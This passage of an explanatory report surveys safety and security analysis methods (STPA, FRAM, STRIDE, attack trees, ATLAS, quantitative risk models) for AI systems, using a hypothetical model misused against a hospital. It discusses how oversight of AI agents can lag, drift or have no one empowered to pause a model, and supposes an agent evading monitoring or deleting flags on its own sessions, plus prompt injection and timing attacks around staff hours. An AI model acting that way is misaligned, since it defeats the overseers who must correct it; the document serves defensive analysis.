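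The staff can also suspend the wrong account. A hospital's security team might be using the model to find and repair the same flaw that the attackers want, and its requests would look much like the attackers'. If the staff suspend the hospital's account during an attack, the hospital loses help when it needs it most (H3). The developer could reduce this risk by verifying defenders in advance and giving them a quick way to reach a person. According to Carlucci and colleagues, false alarms like this also erode trust between controllers, who then become less willing to issue or obey the next command, even when it is justified.

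The third form is the one in the original hospital scenario. The staff suspend the account on Monday, but the model ran the attackers' code at the weekend (H1). Carlucci and colleagues sort loss scenarios with four questions from Thomas, and applying them to this delay produces four quite different explanations:

1. *Why might the controller act unsafely with correct information?* A reviewer reads the flag on Friday, but the rules require a manager's signature and the manager has gone home.
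2. *How might the information be wrong or late?* The flag sits in a queue until Monday.
3. *How might a correct command fail to arrive?* The reviewer suspends the account on Friday, but a program that the attackers have already connected to the model keeps a login that stays valid for three days.
4. *How might the command arrive and still not work?* The account closes on Friday, but the model has already placed code inside the hospital's network, where it goes on running.

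Weekend cover would solve the second problem but not the other three. Better filters would solve none of them, since the filters flagged the attack in every case. The fourth scenario suggests that even Friday evening may be too late. This leads to a measurable requirement that the time between a flag and a suspension be shorter than the time an attacker needs to do damage.

Suppose an attacker needs four hours after the first flag. If the staff work from nine to five on weekdays and read flags immediately, they will read a flag in time only if it arrives between five in the morning and five in the afternoon on a weekday. That is 60 of the 168 hours in a week, so if flags arrive evenly, the staff will read 36% of them in time. The developer could have the software suspend every flagged account outside office hours. But if 190 of the 200 flags on a Saturday are false alarms, up to 190 honest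 customers would be locked out until Monday. The analyst has already recorded locking out honest customers as a hazard, so the developer has to weigh it against the benefit of stopping attackers sooner.

In the last form, the suspension ends too soon. The account's owner appeals, claiming that someone stole the password, and the software restores access after 48 hours, the limit the rules set for an unresolved appeal. The investigators need five days, but the attacker is back on the third (H1), so the developer needs a rule that a suspension lasts until an investigator closes the case. This form applies only to commands that stay in force for a while. Carlucci and colleagues recorded no examples of it for their seven control actions, probably because several of them, such as shutting down a running copy of a model, are over at once.

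The same procedure applies when there is no catastrophe or attacker, as with the honest customer whose request to tidy up led the model to delete another department's records. The controller is the model, the control action is "run code", and the unsafe control action is deleting records that someone else still needs (H2). The customer had granted permission for the whole database, and the model had no information about the other department.

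### FMEA and STPA on machine-learning systems

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) presents FMEA and STPA as complementary, but notes that little work had examined what machine learning practitioners thought of them. There was also little evidence on what the methods would find. Rismani and colleagues tried both on software that generates images from text. They interviewed eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such software and held workshops with fifteen artists who used it. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters for prompts and images, and using the finished product to plan a video. They did not adapt either method to look for social or ethical risks.

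| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Planning a video | 11 | 9 |

The totals are 47 each, but the researchers describe the analyses as illustrations, so the counts are weak evidence of which method finds more. With both methods, the researchers noticed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, whose artists might then find the software less useful. The researchers found problems between teams only with STPA. The team responsible for ethics and safety might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to use them. The product team might also never see the results of the filter that checks finished images, and so set the model's limits wrongly.

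This is some evidence that STPA directs attention to the places where one team hands work to another. But the comparison isn't fair, because the same person led both analyses and could easily have carried ideas from one into the other. None of the researchers had ten or more years' experience in safety engineering, and they assumed parts of the control structure because companies rarely publish such details. They checked their findings against published research, but acknowledged that it is hard to validate predictions of problems that have not yet happened.

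Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, later tested whether STPA would work on very different kinds of AI. They analysed a simple statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The four stages applied to all three systems, but the analysts had to interpret some stages differently.

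The researchers had to widen the idea of a loss. Death and injury were the obvious losses for the two medical systems, but those for the image generators included loss of creativity, diversity and reputation. Stakeholders may disagree about such losses in a way they do not about plane crashes. The researchers argue that listing losses at the start at least makes omissions visible, so that others can object.

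The control structure was harder to draw because an AI system can change roles. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls the doctor, and the analyst has to move it up the diagram. An accuracy test would give the same result under either policy, but a false alarm is much more likely to lead to a wrong decision under the second, because the doctor has less freedom to overrule it.

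The researchers also found a type of loss scenario that analysts of conventional machines seldom need to consider. It occurs when safeguards no longer fit what a model can do because developers have retrained or updated it, or customers have found new uses for it. In the example system, a new version might finish in twenty minutes a task that took the old one four hours. The four-hour limit on reading flags would then be too long to protect anyone, even though the staff, filters and rota had not changed. Analysts therefore need to repeat an STPA when the model changes, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

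### Gaps in the written plan

Carlucci and colleagues applied these methods to a frontier developer that lets AI agents write code for internal use. The agents can alter the company's software and perhaps the tools that train and test future models. The researchers define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled a typical developer from public documents, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than studying a particular company, and assumed that it already had monitoring, code review and restrictions on what agents could do.

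Their STPA produced about 250 loss scenarios, which they drafted with the help of a language model and condensed into 35 general types. Many involve delay. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down an agent only after it has produced dangerous output, because the company decides too slowly or the warning is stuck in a queue. In the public documents that give a figure, human review comes about 30 minutes after an agent's session ends. Whether that is fast enough depends on what an agent can do in that time.

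The researchers also used **systems-theoretic early concept analysis** (STECA), a method related to STPA for systems that exist mainly on paper, to check whether developers' published plans were complete enough to work. The analyst lists every controller, control action and feedback channel mentioned in a written plan of operation, then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether controllers whose work overlaps can coordinate. In the example system, STECA would pick up the vague rule about withdrawing the model at weekends, which gives the company the power to act but doesn't say who in the company holds it.

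Frontier developers do not publish a plan of operation as such, so the researchers wrote one from safety frameworks, reports on individual AI models and laws already in force. They turned it into a model with 21 rows, each with fields for a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. They left a field blank when the documents lacked the information. They found about 50 problems of completeness or consistency.

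Four of the 21 control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may reach;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries;
- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to a safer alternative, when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the summaries and the incident reports. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, and Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders cannot check. They found a similar gap in the rules that the software enforces. For example, the documents describe how software blocks unapproved commands, but not who decides which commands to approve or who notices if the list of approved commands grows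 too long.

The researchers' most striking claim is that the plan gives a named officer the authority to expand deployment but gives nobody the authority to contract it. The officer can let staff use a new model temporarily before a full audit is complete, but the power to pause or restrict that model afterwards is one of the four actions without an executor. Another row of the researchers' table weakens the claim, because it gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. A more accurate claim would be that the public documents identify who makes planned decisions in both directions, but not who can stop a model at short notice. That is still a serious gap, because the developer would then have little time to work out whose decision it is.

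Combining documents from several companies may also make matters look better than they are, because the typical developer in the analysis counts as having a safeguard even if only one company describes it. A STECA of any single company's documents could therefore contain more blanks than this one.

### Drift without failure

A company could fill every gap in its plan and still become less safe through ordinary work. Analysts use the **functional resonance analysis method** (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, to examine how this might happen. They describe the system as a set of functions, such as "read flags", and record up to six aspects of each: its input, output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses, what regulates it, and its time limits. They then connect functions wherever the output of one affects another. Finally, they consider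 how each function varies in everyday practice and what happens when several vary at once.

Suppose that in January, the example system's filters flag 90% of attacks, the staff read 95% of the flags, and they judge 90% of those correctly. The developer then stops 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77%, of attacks. The number of customers grows over the year. Engineers relax the filters slightly after complaints, and the staff skip a few more flags and spend less time on the rest. By December, all three figures are 80%, which the managers consider acceptable for each one. The developer now stops 0.80³, or about 51%, of attacks. No part has failed, and there is no single event that anyone would report as an incident. (FRAM is a qualitative method and would not normally produce these figures, but it would lead an analyst to notice that the same pressure was pushing all three functions in the same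 direction.)

Carlucci and colleagues describe this pattern at their frontier developer. The same policies govern the programmers, the agent, the review of its code and the monitoring of its behaviour, so if the policies drift, all the safeguards weaken together. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, engineers remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows faster than the time available to review them. Each decision is reasonable by itself. Monitoring also happens after the agent has finished, so a warning may reach the reviewer after the code is in use.

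The researchers found three other patterns. A company may upgrade its agent overnight but keep using monitoring tools tuned to the old one. The agent's code gradually becomes the standard by which people and tests judge its later code, so any consistent bias ends up in the checks that should catch it. Because the agent submits an explanation with its code, a reviewer may look for confirmation of the explanation instead of examining the code independently. Giving the reviewer more time would not necessarily help.

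They discarded two other candidate patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance. They also had to change one of FRAM's assumptions. FRAM analysts usually expect technology to behave consistently and people to vary, but an AI agent may handle the same task differently each time.

If drift is a real danger, a published framework is not enough to show that a developer's safeguards work. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors should regularly see figures such as the time from alert to intervention, the number of code changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Developers could give the full figures to an auditor in confidence and publish only totals, since the details might help someone evade the safeguards.

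### Effort, missing information and deliberate opponents

Developers often object that the analysis takes too long. The lead analyst in Rismani and colleagues' study of image software spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, or 60 to 72 hours for six analyses, not counting the interviews and workshops. These analyses were partial, and the control structures were fairly simple. A full STPA of a frontier developer would cover many more controllers, and every control action adds more questions. Koessler and Schuett "encouraged" AI companies to use STPA, a weaker endorsement than they gave to sorting risks into lists or collecting expert forecasts.

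Mylius replies that companies can adopt STPA gradually. An analyst can focus on the unsafe control actions that lead to one particularly serious loss, although this still requires a detailed control structure. The analyst can reuse much of that structure for the next model, and someone who already works in system safety can learn STPA in a few weeks. Google has piloted it on the reliability of its own services. Mylius also tried it on a published plan for supervising an AI agent and found technical, human and organisational causes of harm, but does not claim that only STPA could have found them. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a small trial, record its cost and compare the results with those of their existing methods.

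That seems a sensible way to settle the matter, because part of the case for STPA is its thoroughness, which has limits. Analysts can check that they have asked all four questions about every control action in the diagram, but they cannot use those questions to find a controller they left out. If the table for the example system had omitted the managers, nobody would have examined the rota. Analysts also have to decide what counts as a loss, where the boundary lies and how much detail to include, so two teams may produce different results. The written record at least lets other people see and challenge those decisions.

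Some relationships also fit badly into a diagram of commands and feedback. Rismani and colleagues give the examples of people making decisions together and influencing one another informally. For instance, a reviewer might hesitate to suspend a large customer because a colleague in sales is friendly with its director, without any command to do so. An analyst could include this in a loss scenario, but the diagram would give them little help in thinking of it.

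Lack of information is a greater difficulty for outsiders. Public documents describe work as the company plans it, whereas FRAM depends on observing how people actually do it. Carlucci and colleagues could show that policies might drift at a frontier developer, but not whether they had drifted or how far. They also chose not to rank their findings by likelihood or severity, because a ranking based on public documents would have looked more precise than it was. A developer could use its own records of alerts, reviews and exceptions to answer many of these questions, if its analysts have enough time and independence to report unwelcome results.

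Deliberate opponents are a problem even for analysts with full access. FRAM assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would fail if an AI agent adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring, and it would also fail for a human attacker. Flags that come at random sometimes arrive when the office is empty, but an attacker who knows the staff's hours can make sure that all of them do, and the share read in time would then fall from 36% to zero. An STPA analyst can allow for this by treating an attack on Friday evening as a worst-case condition. But the four questions only help the analyst find weak points in the developer's control, and give little guidance on which of them an attacker would discover, combine or prefer.

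## Thinking through what an attacker could do

Security engineers start with the attacker, because someone who can time an attack for when the office is empty can also look for other gaps. Suppose the example system's filters miss one attack in ten, and nearly all of the misses involve the same kind of request. An attacker who notices this can send only that kind, and the filters will stop almost none of them. An analyst who expects such an attacker therefore cares more about a safeguard's worst gap than its average performance.

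Analysts look for these gaps by asking about assets, entry points and attackers. An **asset** is anything an attacker would want to steal, damage or misuse, such as customers' data, the model's weights or its hacking skill. An **entry point** is any place where an outsider can get something into the system, such as customers' requests or the web pages that the model reads.

### Four questions and a diagram

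Much of today's practice follows four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack introduced in a book, as Tufts University recounts in its teaching material. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, presents them as a common language for people across a business:

1. **What are we working on?** The team describes the system, usually with a diagram.
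2. **What can go wrong?** It looks for threats to each part.
3. **What are we going to do about it?** It decides which threats to remove, reduce or accept.
4. **Did we do a good job?** It checks the analysis and the fixes.

The last question in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* is whether the team did a "good enough" job. The word "enough" implies that the analysis has to stop somewhere, but with or without it, the question provides no way to measure what the team has missed.

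Many teams answer the first question with a **data-flow diagram**. Rectangles stand for outside people and systems, circles for programs, parallel lines for stored data, and arrows for data moving between them. Dashed lines mark **trust boundaries**, which separate parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. An outside attacker has to get something across at least one of these lines, so analysts pay most attention to the arrows that cross them. A table can hold the main arrows for the example system:

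| Data | From | To | Crosses a trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Customer | Filters, then model | Yes, because almost anyone can open an account |
| Web page | Internet | Model | Yes, because anyone can publish a page |
| Code | Model | Workspace that runs code | Yes, because an attacker may have shaped the code |
| Flag | Filters | Flag queue | No |
| Suspension | Staff | Account records | No |

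The control structure in the previous section had no row for web pages, because nobody uses them to give the system commands. They appear here because data flows in from them. The managers who set the rota were in the control structure but are not here, because they send no data to the software. An analyst who used only one of the two diagrams would have overlooked either the web pages or the rota.

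### STRIDE on two parts of the example system

To answer the second question, analysts often use STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. The analyst asks how each kind of threat could affect each element of the diagram. All six can apply to a program, but spoofing and elevation of privilege don't normally apply to stored data.

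| Threat | The model and its tools | The flag queue |
|---|---|---|
| **Spoofing:** posing as someone or something else | Another program acts under the model's identity | – |
| **Tampering:** changing data or code without permission | Someone alters the files the model relies on | Someone edits or deletes flags before staff read them |
| **Repudiation:** denying an action when no record can prove it | A customer denies requesting an action, and the logs do not show whether the customer or the model chose it | A flag disappears, and no record shows who dismissed it |
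| **Information disclosure:** revealing data to the wrong people | The model shows one customer another's data | A customer learns which sessions raised flags |
| **Denial of service:** making something unavailable | Someone uses up the model's computing budget | Someone causes so many false alarms that staff cannot reach the real ones |
| **Elevation of privilege:** gaining powers one should not have | A customer gets the model to use permissions that the customer lacks | – |

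Several entries for the model reflect problems that NIST has found with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials, so nobody can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and keeping a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter.

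Engineers could overload the queue by accident, as in the earlier examples, but an attacker could also do it on purpose. Checking the staff's workload before each filter update would not prevent a deliberate overload. The developer could instead group flags by account, so that no single customer can fill the queue.

Honest customers who lose access want to know why, but an attacker could use a full explanation to learn what to avoid. The developer might give a detailed explanation only after a person has reviewed the customer's appeal.

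### Attack trees

STRIDE produces a list of separate threats, whereas attackers combine them. Analysts can show the combinations in an **attack tree**, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top, with the ways of reaching it underneath. Under "or", any one branch is enough. Under "and", the attacker needs every branch. The analyst can then estimate what each step would cost. With invented costs, a tree for the example system might look like this:

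- **Goal:** finish an attack before losing access to the model (or)
  - Raise no flags: $40,000
  - Finish before anyone reads the flags (and)
    - Learn when the staff work: $1,000
    - Prepare an attack that fits the gap: $9,000
  - Continue after a suspension (and)
    - Hold a second account: $2,000
    - Keep enough of the work to resume it: $20,000

The analyst adds up the costs of steps joined by "and" and takes the lowest cost among options joined by "or". The three routes cost $40,000, $10,000 and $22,000, so the attack costs $10,000. If the developer improves the filters until avoiding them costs $400,000, the attack still costs $10,000, because the cheapest route is unchanged. If the developer instead closes the second route by paying for reviewers around the clock, the cost rises to $22,000. A group with $15,000 could no longer afford the attack, but the professional team in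 the EU code's definition, which has up to one million euros, still could.

The calculation covers only the routes somebody has drawn. If it leaves out a fourth route that costs $3,000, the analyst will have recommended the wrong defence with some confidence.

### Catalogues of attacks on AI

Analysts can use catalogues of attacks to help them think of routes. The best known for AI is ATLAS, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are general ways of achieving them. Most of the tactics, such as reconnaissance, also apply to ordinary computer networks, but CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* identifies two that are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much access the attacker has, from sending queries to holding the weights, and "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations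 such as training a substitute model to practise on.

The ATLAS release dated 27 May (MITRE, 2026) contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques, or about 170 techniques including sub-techniques. EC-Council, which trains security professionals, also counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. Not every entry records a real attack. Since September 2025, ATLAS has labelled each technique with the strength of the evidence for it, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" techniques as those shown to work in a research or academic setting.

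ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. For attacks that criminals might carry out with a model's help, such as the one on the hospital, an analyst would use ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. Some researchers also use ATT&CK to structure a quantitative risk model. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. The same release added techniques that involve AI and a case in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems.

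The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes much shorter lists. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a list of ten risks for AI agents and updated its longer taxonomy of threats and mitigations. OWASP says more than 100 specialists contributed to the list of ten. The first risk is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. The blogger felipepenha summarises the last two as people approving risky actions because they trust an agent's output too much, and "rogue agents" that act outside their design or guardrails. OWASP also has a separate top ten for applications built on language models. Akamai finds that the 2026 edition of that list puts more emphasis on agents and still ranks prompt injection first.

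The US government agency NIST (2026) also published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in November, with a new index for attacks on agents. It invited comments until 18 December.

### When the system is a language model

In a **prompt injection**, text from an untrusted source leads the model to act as if it had received a legitimate instruction. Prompt injection comes first on OWASP's list because a language model receives the developer's rules, the customer's request and the contents of a web page through the same channel. In older software, engineers can keep instructions apart from data. For example, a database can receive a command first and a customer's text afterwards, and it will never run the text as a command. On the data-flow diagram, trusted and untrusted text meet inside the circle that stands for the model, where the analyst cannot draw a dashed line between them.

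Infosecurity Magazine's article argues that developers will probably never fully remove this weakness, because it comes from the same ability to follow ordinary language that makes the model useful. If so, the analyst should assume that some injections will succeed and ask what the model could do next. OWASP's principle of "least agency" follows from this. Aikido explains it as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. For example, if the model that reads web pages has no access to payroll records, an injected instruction cannot make it expose them.

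Results also vary between runs. A conventional flaw usually either works or does not, so one test can be enough. With a language model, the analyst has to estimate how often an attack succeeds and how many times the attacker can try. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker with 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Limiting repeated attempts may therefore reduce risk more than slightly improving a filter. Variation also makes it harder to learn from incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a NIST workshop where participants discussed how hard it is to reproduce an incident when the system may behave differently the next time.

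The largest change is that the model can itself be the threat actor. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. SI stands for "super intelligence", which is what US agencies now call AI. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Actions that result from a prompt injection don't count as uninstructed, because an adversary directed them.

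The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". For the example system, an analyst could go back to the STRIDE table, treat the model as the attacker, and check whether the code the model runs can reach the flag queue. If it can, the model could delete the flags on its own sessions. Engineers can close that path without knowing whether the model would ever try to use it, which helps when nobody can say with confidence what a model is inclined to do.

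### New attacks and accidents

The main objection to catalogues is that past attacks are a poor guide to new ones. ATLAS's growth supports this. It had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 101 the following May, so an analyst who checked a system against every technique in the earlier release would have considered at most 65% of those in the later one. Specialists probably already knew about some of the added attacks, but the analysis would have missed those too. Attackers can also read the catalogues and look for attacks that are not listed. STRIDE goes out of date more slowly because its categories describe what an attacker achieves, but they are so broad that an analyst could work through all of them and still not think of a new kind of attack.

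Accidents are a problem for the whole approach, since they have no attacker. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive requests in under an hour, which also disrupted business transactions. STRIDE might have helped by chance, because an analyst worried about someone using up the agent's budget on purpose would have recommended a spending limit, which works whatever the cause.

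It would have helped less in the case of the honest customer and the deleted records, where nobody impersonated anyone and no data improperly crossed a boundary. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. NIST is considering separate guidance for such cases.

One argument for catalogues is that they are easy to update. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and introduced rapid reports on major incidents. Other analysts can therefore learn from one organisation's bad experience within weeks, whereas an insight from a private workshop may never be shared. Frequent updates help with attacks that somebody has already suffered or demonstrated, but they do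 not help the first victim of a new one.

Catalogues also make analyses comparable. If two teams label their findings with ATLAS techniques, a reader can see that one considered poisoned training data and the other did not. The consultancy Thoughtworks finds in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that without a shared vocabulary, people often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. A team could also treat ATLAS itself as a checkbox exercise.

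*Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends that frontier developers start with the broad functions that risk management has to cover, and also build detailed catalogues of attackers' techniques for later use. That order makes sense for a developer that has not yet decided who reads the flags. Once a developer has decided, the value of the security engineers' methods depends on how they perform in practice. Researchers have tested this by measuring STRIDE's recall and precision and by studying the assumptions in 96 STRIDE models.

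## Putting numbers on each step of a scenario

An attack tree with costs shows which route would be cheapest for an attacker, but a developer also needs to know how often attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. Some researchers argue that properly identifying a risk requires breaking its scenario into steps that can be estimated. One step might be a criminal group using a language model to find flaws in software. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes this breakdown part of risk identification. SaferAI, the AI risk management organisation that produced the framework, has since tried the idea on cyberattacks.

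A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to work out how strong they have to be. Campos and colleagues would start from a risk tolerance, the most risk society is willing to accept, which they think regulators should set. Suppose the tolerance for one kind of attack is an expected loss of $15 million a year, and analysts estimate that releasing a model without safeguards would lead to expected losses of $30 million a year. The safeguards then have to prevent at least half the losses, and the developer can test whether they do.

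### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation break scenarios down with two kinds of diagram. A **fault tree** traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An **event tree** traces the possible consequences of one initiating event, branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail.

For the example system, the unwanted event at the top of a fault tree might be that an attacker's account is not suspended in time. Suppose the developer now has software that suspends flagged accounts outside office hours. The unwanted event then occurs if the filters miss the attack, *or* if they flag it when staff cannot read the flag soon enough *and* the automatic suspension fails.

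The analyst multiplies the probabilities of causes joined by "and". If 64% of flags arrive at a bad time and the automatic suspension fails in 25% of cases, the chance of no timely response is 0.64 × 0.25, or 16%. For causes joined by "or", the analyst multiplies the chances of avoiding each one and subtracts the result from 1. If the filters miss 10% of attacks and there is no timely response in 16% of cases, the attacker keeps the account in 1 − (0.90 × 0.84), or about 24%, of cases.

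An event tree starts with the attack and follows what happens next. Out of 1,000 attacks, the filters flag 900, and the developer suspends 756 of those accounts in time. The other 244 attacks go ahead. If the hospitals restore their records within a day in half of these cases, 122 attacks cause a brief disruption and 122 cause a long outage. An analyst can use the fault tree to estimate how often a safeguard fails and the event tree to estimate the consequences.

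These figures assume that flags arrive evenly through the week. If an attacker acted only when the office was empty, the chance of keeping the account would rise from 24% to 32.5%.

### From attempts to expected losses

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns such probabilities into a measure of risk by multiplying three quantities: how often someone starts the sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence happens, and the harm that results. An invented example shows how this works for attacks on hospitals. Each probability applies only to attackers who have completed the earlier steps.

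| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 |
| Attacker gets into the network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacker takes over an administrator's account | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Attacker disables the records and backups | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Successful attacks a year | 2 | 6 |
| Annual loss at $5 million each | $10 million | $30 million |

AI triples the expected loss here, although no single figure has more than doubled. If AI had only increased the number of attempts, there would be three successful attacks a year, and if it had only helped with the administrator's account, there would be four. Estimating the two effects separately and adding them would give an increase of $15 million in expected losses, but the combined increase is $20 million.

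The table also shows where a better model could do the most damage. AI could at most double the chance of getting into the network, because that chance is already 0.5. But a model that raised the chance of success at the last step from 0.1 to 0.8 would lead to 48 successful attacks and $240 million in losses. The developer therefore has good reason to test whether its next model can help disable backups.

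The $5 million figure is an average, so it could describe 100 attacks in which 99 cost $1 million each and one costs $401 million. In a year with six successful attacks, there would be a 94% chance that none was the expensive kind and that the total loss was $6 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events account for much of the harm, and they advise modelling those events separately.

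### SaferAI's six steps

The full method has six steps:

1. Analysts combine lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, and select a small number of scenarios.
2. They break each scenario into factors. For deliberate attacks, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. They estimate every factor for a world without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review.
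4. For each factor, they choose an indicator of what AI can do, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. They ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' estimates and multiplies the values together, which gives a range of possible annual losses.

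Once experts have estimated the factors at several levels of benchmark performance, analysts can test a new model and estimate its risk without consulting the experts again. This works only if the benchmark measures the skills that the attack requires.

Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide a scenario. A narrow step is easier to estimate than a whole attack and shows more about where defences would help. But an expert who estimates how often a state's hackers get into a network can draw on everything they know about such break-ins. If the analysts divide the question into three specific methods of entry, the estimate covers only those three. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when they have good data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers do it.

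*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and measures harm in dollars. Its indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair.

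### Asking experts for the numbers

There are no statistics on how criminals will use future models, so analysts rely on **expert elicitation**, a structured procedure for getting estimates from specialists. SaferAI uses a version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone and answers every question with the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their estimates privately. They don't have to agree, and the analysts combine the final estimates.

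In the cyber study, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. The specialists considered one of the nine scenarios, in which a criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals its data and demands a ransom. The model had ten factors and each benchmark had five levels of difficulty, so a full set of answers required 50 estimates in each of the two rounds.

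The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their probability estimates may have differed less partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average, where 1 would mean that the ranges always widened with distance and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so the pattern was much stronger for some experts than for others. These correlations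 don't show who was right, because the whole group could be wrong. A few answers were odd. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure for attacks without it, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

A few high estimates can dominate the result. If eight experts expect a loss of $20 million and one expects $200 million, the average is $40 million, twice what eight of the nine expect. In the ransomware scenario, the mean loss was also higher than the range containing the middle half of the simulated results. A developer who saw only the mean would not know how much it depended on the highest estimates.

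SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. The researchers altered three of the 12 probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasoning behind them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert. For example, they raised the chance that attackers could run their code from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested about 60%. The expert's comments on the other two were also closer to the original figures. This is mildly encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, and the researchers had warned the reviewer that some values might be false.

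Few people have the expertise to make these estimates, and a single risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work. The researchers therefore also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' predicted increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The published comparison of all nine scenarios uses the language model's estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values. The researchers think this comparison may understate the risk.

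### Nine models of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI available in October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. They estimated further increases for an AI that could reliably do all the tasks in both benchmarks. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important one.

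The researchers chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so we can infer little from the increase in seven of the nine about what proportion of all cyberattacks AI makes worse. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. The researchers acknowledge that neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving people, so this estimate depends on someone's judgement of how well a model that can solve hacking puzzles would write a convincing email.

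The two scenarios in which AI reduced the expected loss were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation is that an unreliable AI tool could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The researchers also found that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. This can lower the average even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the researchers calculated the mean as:

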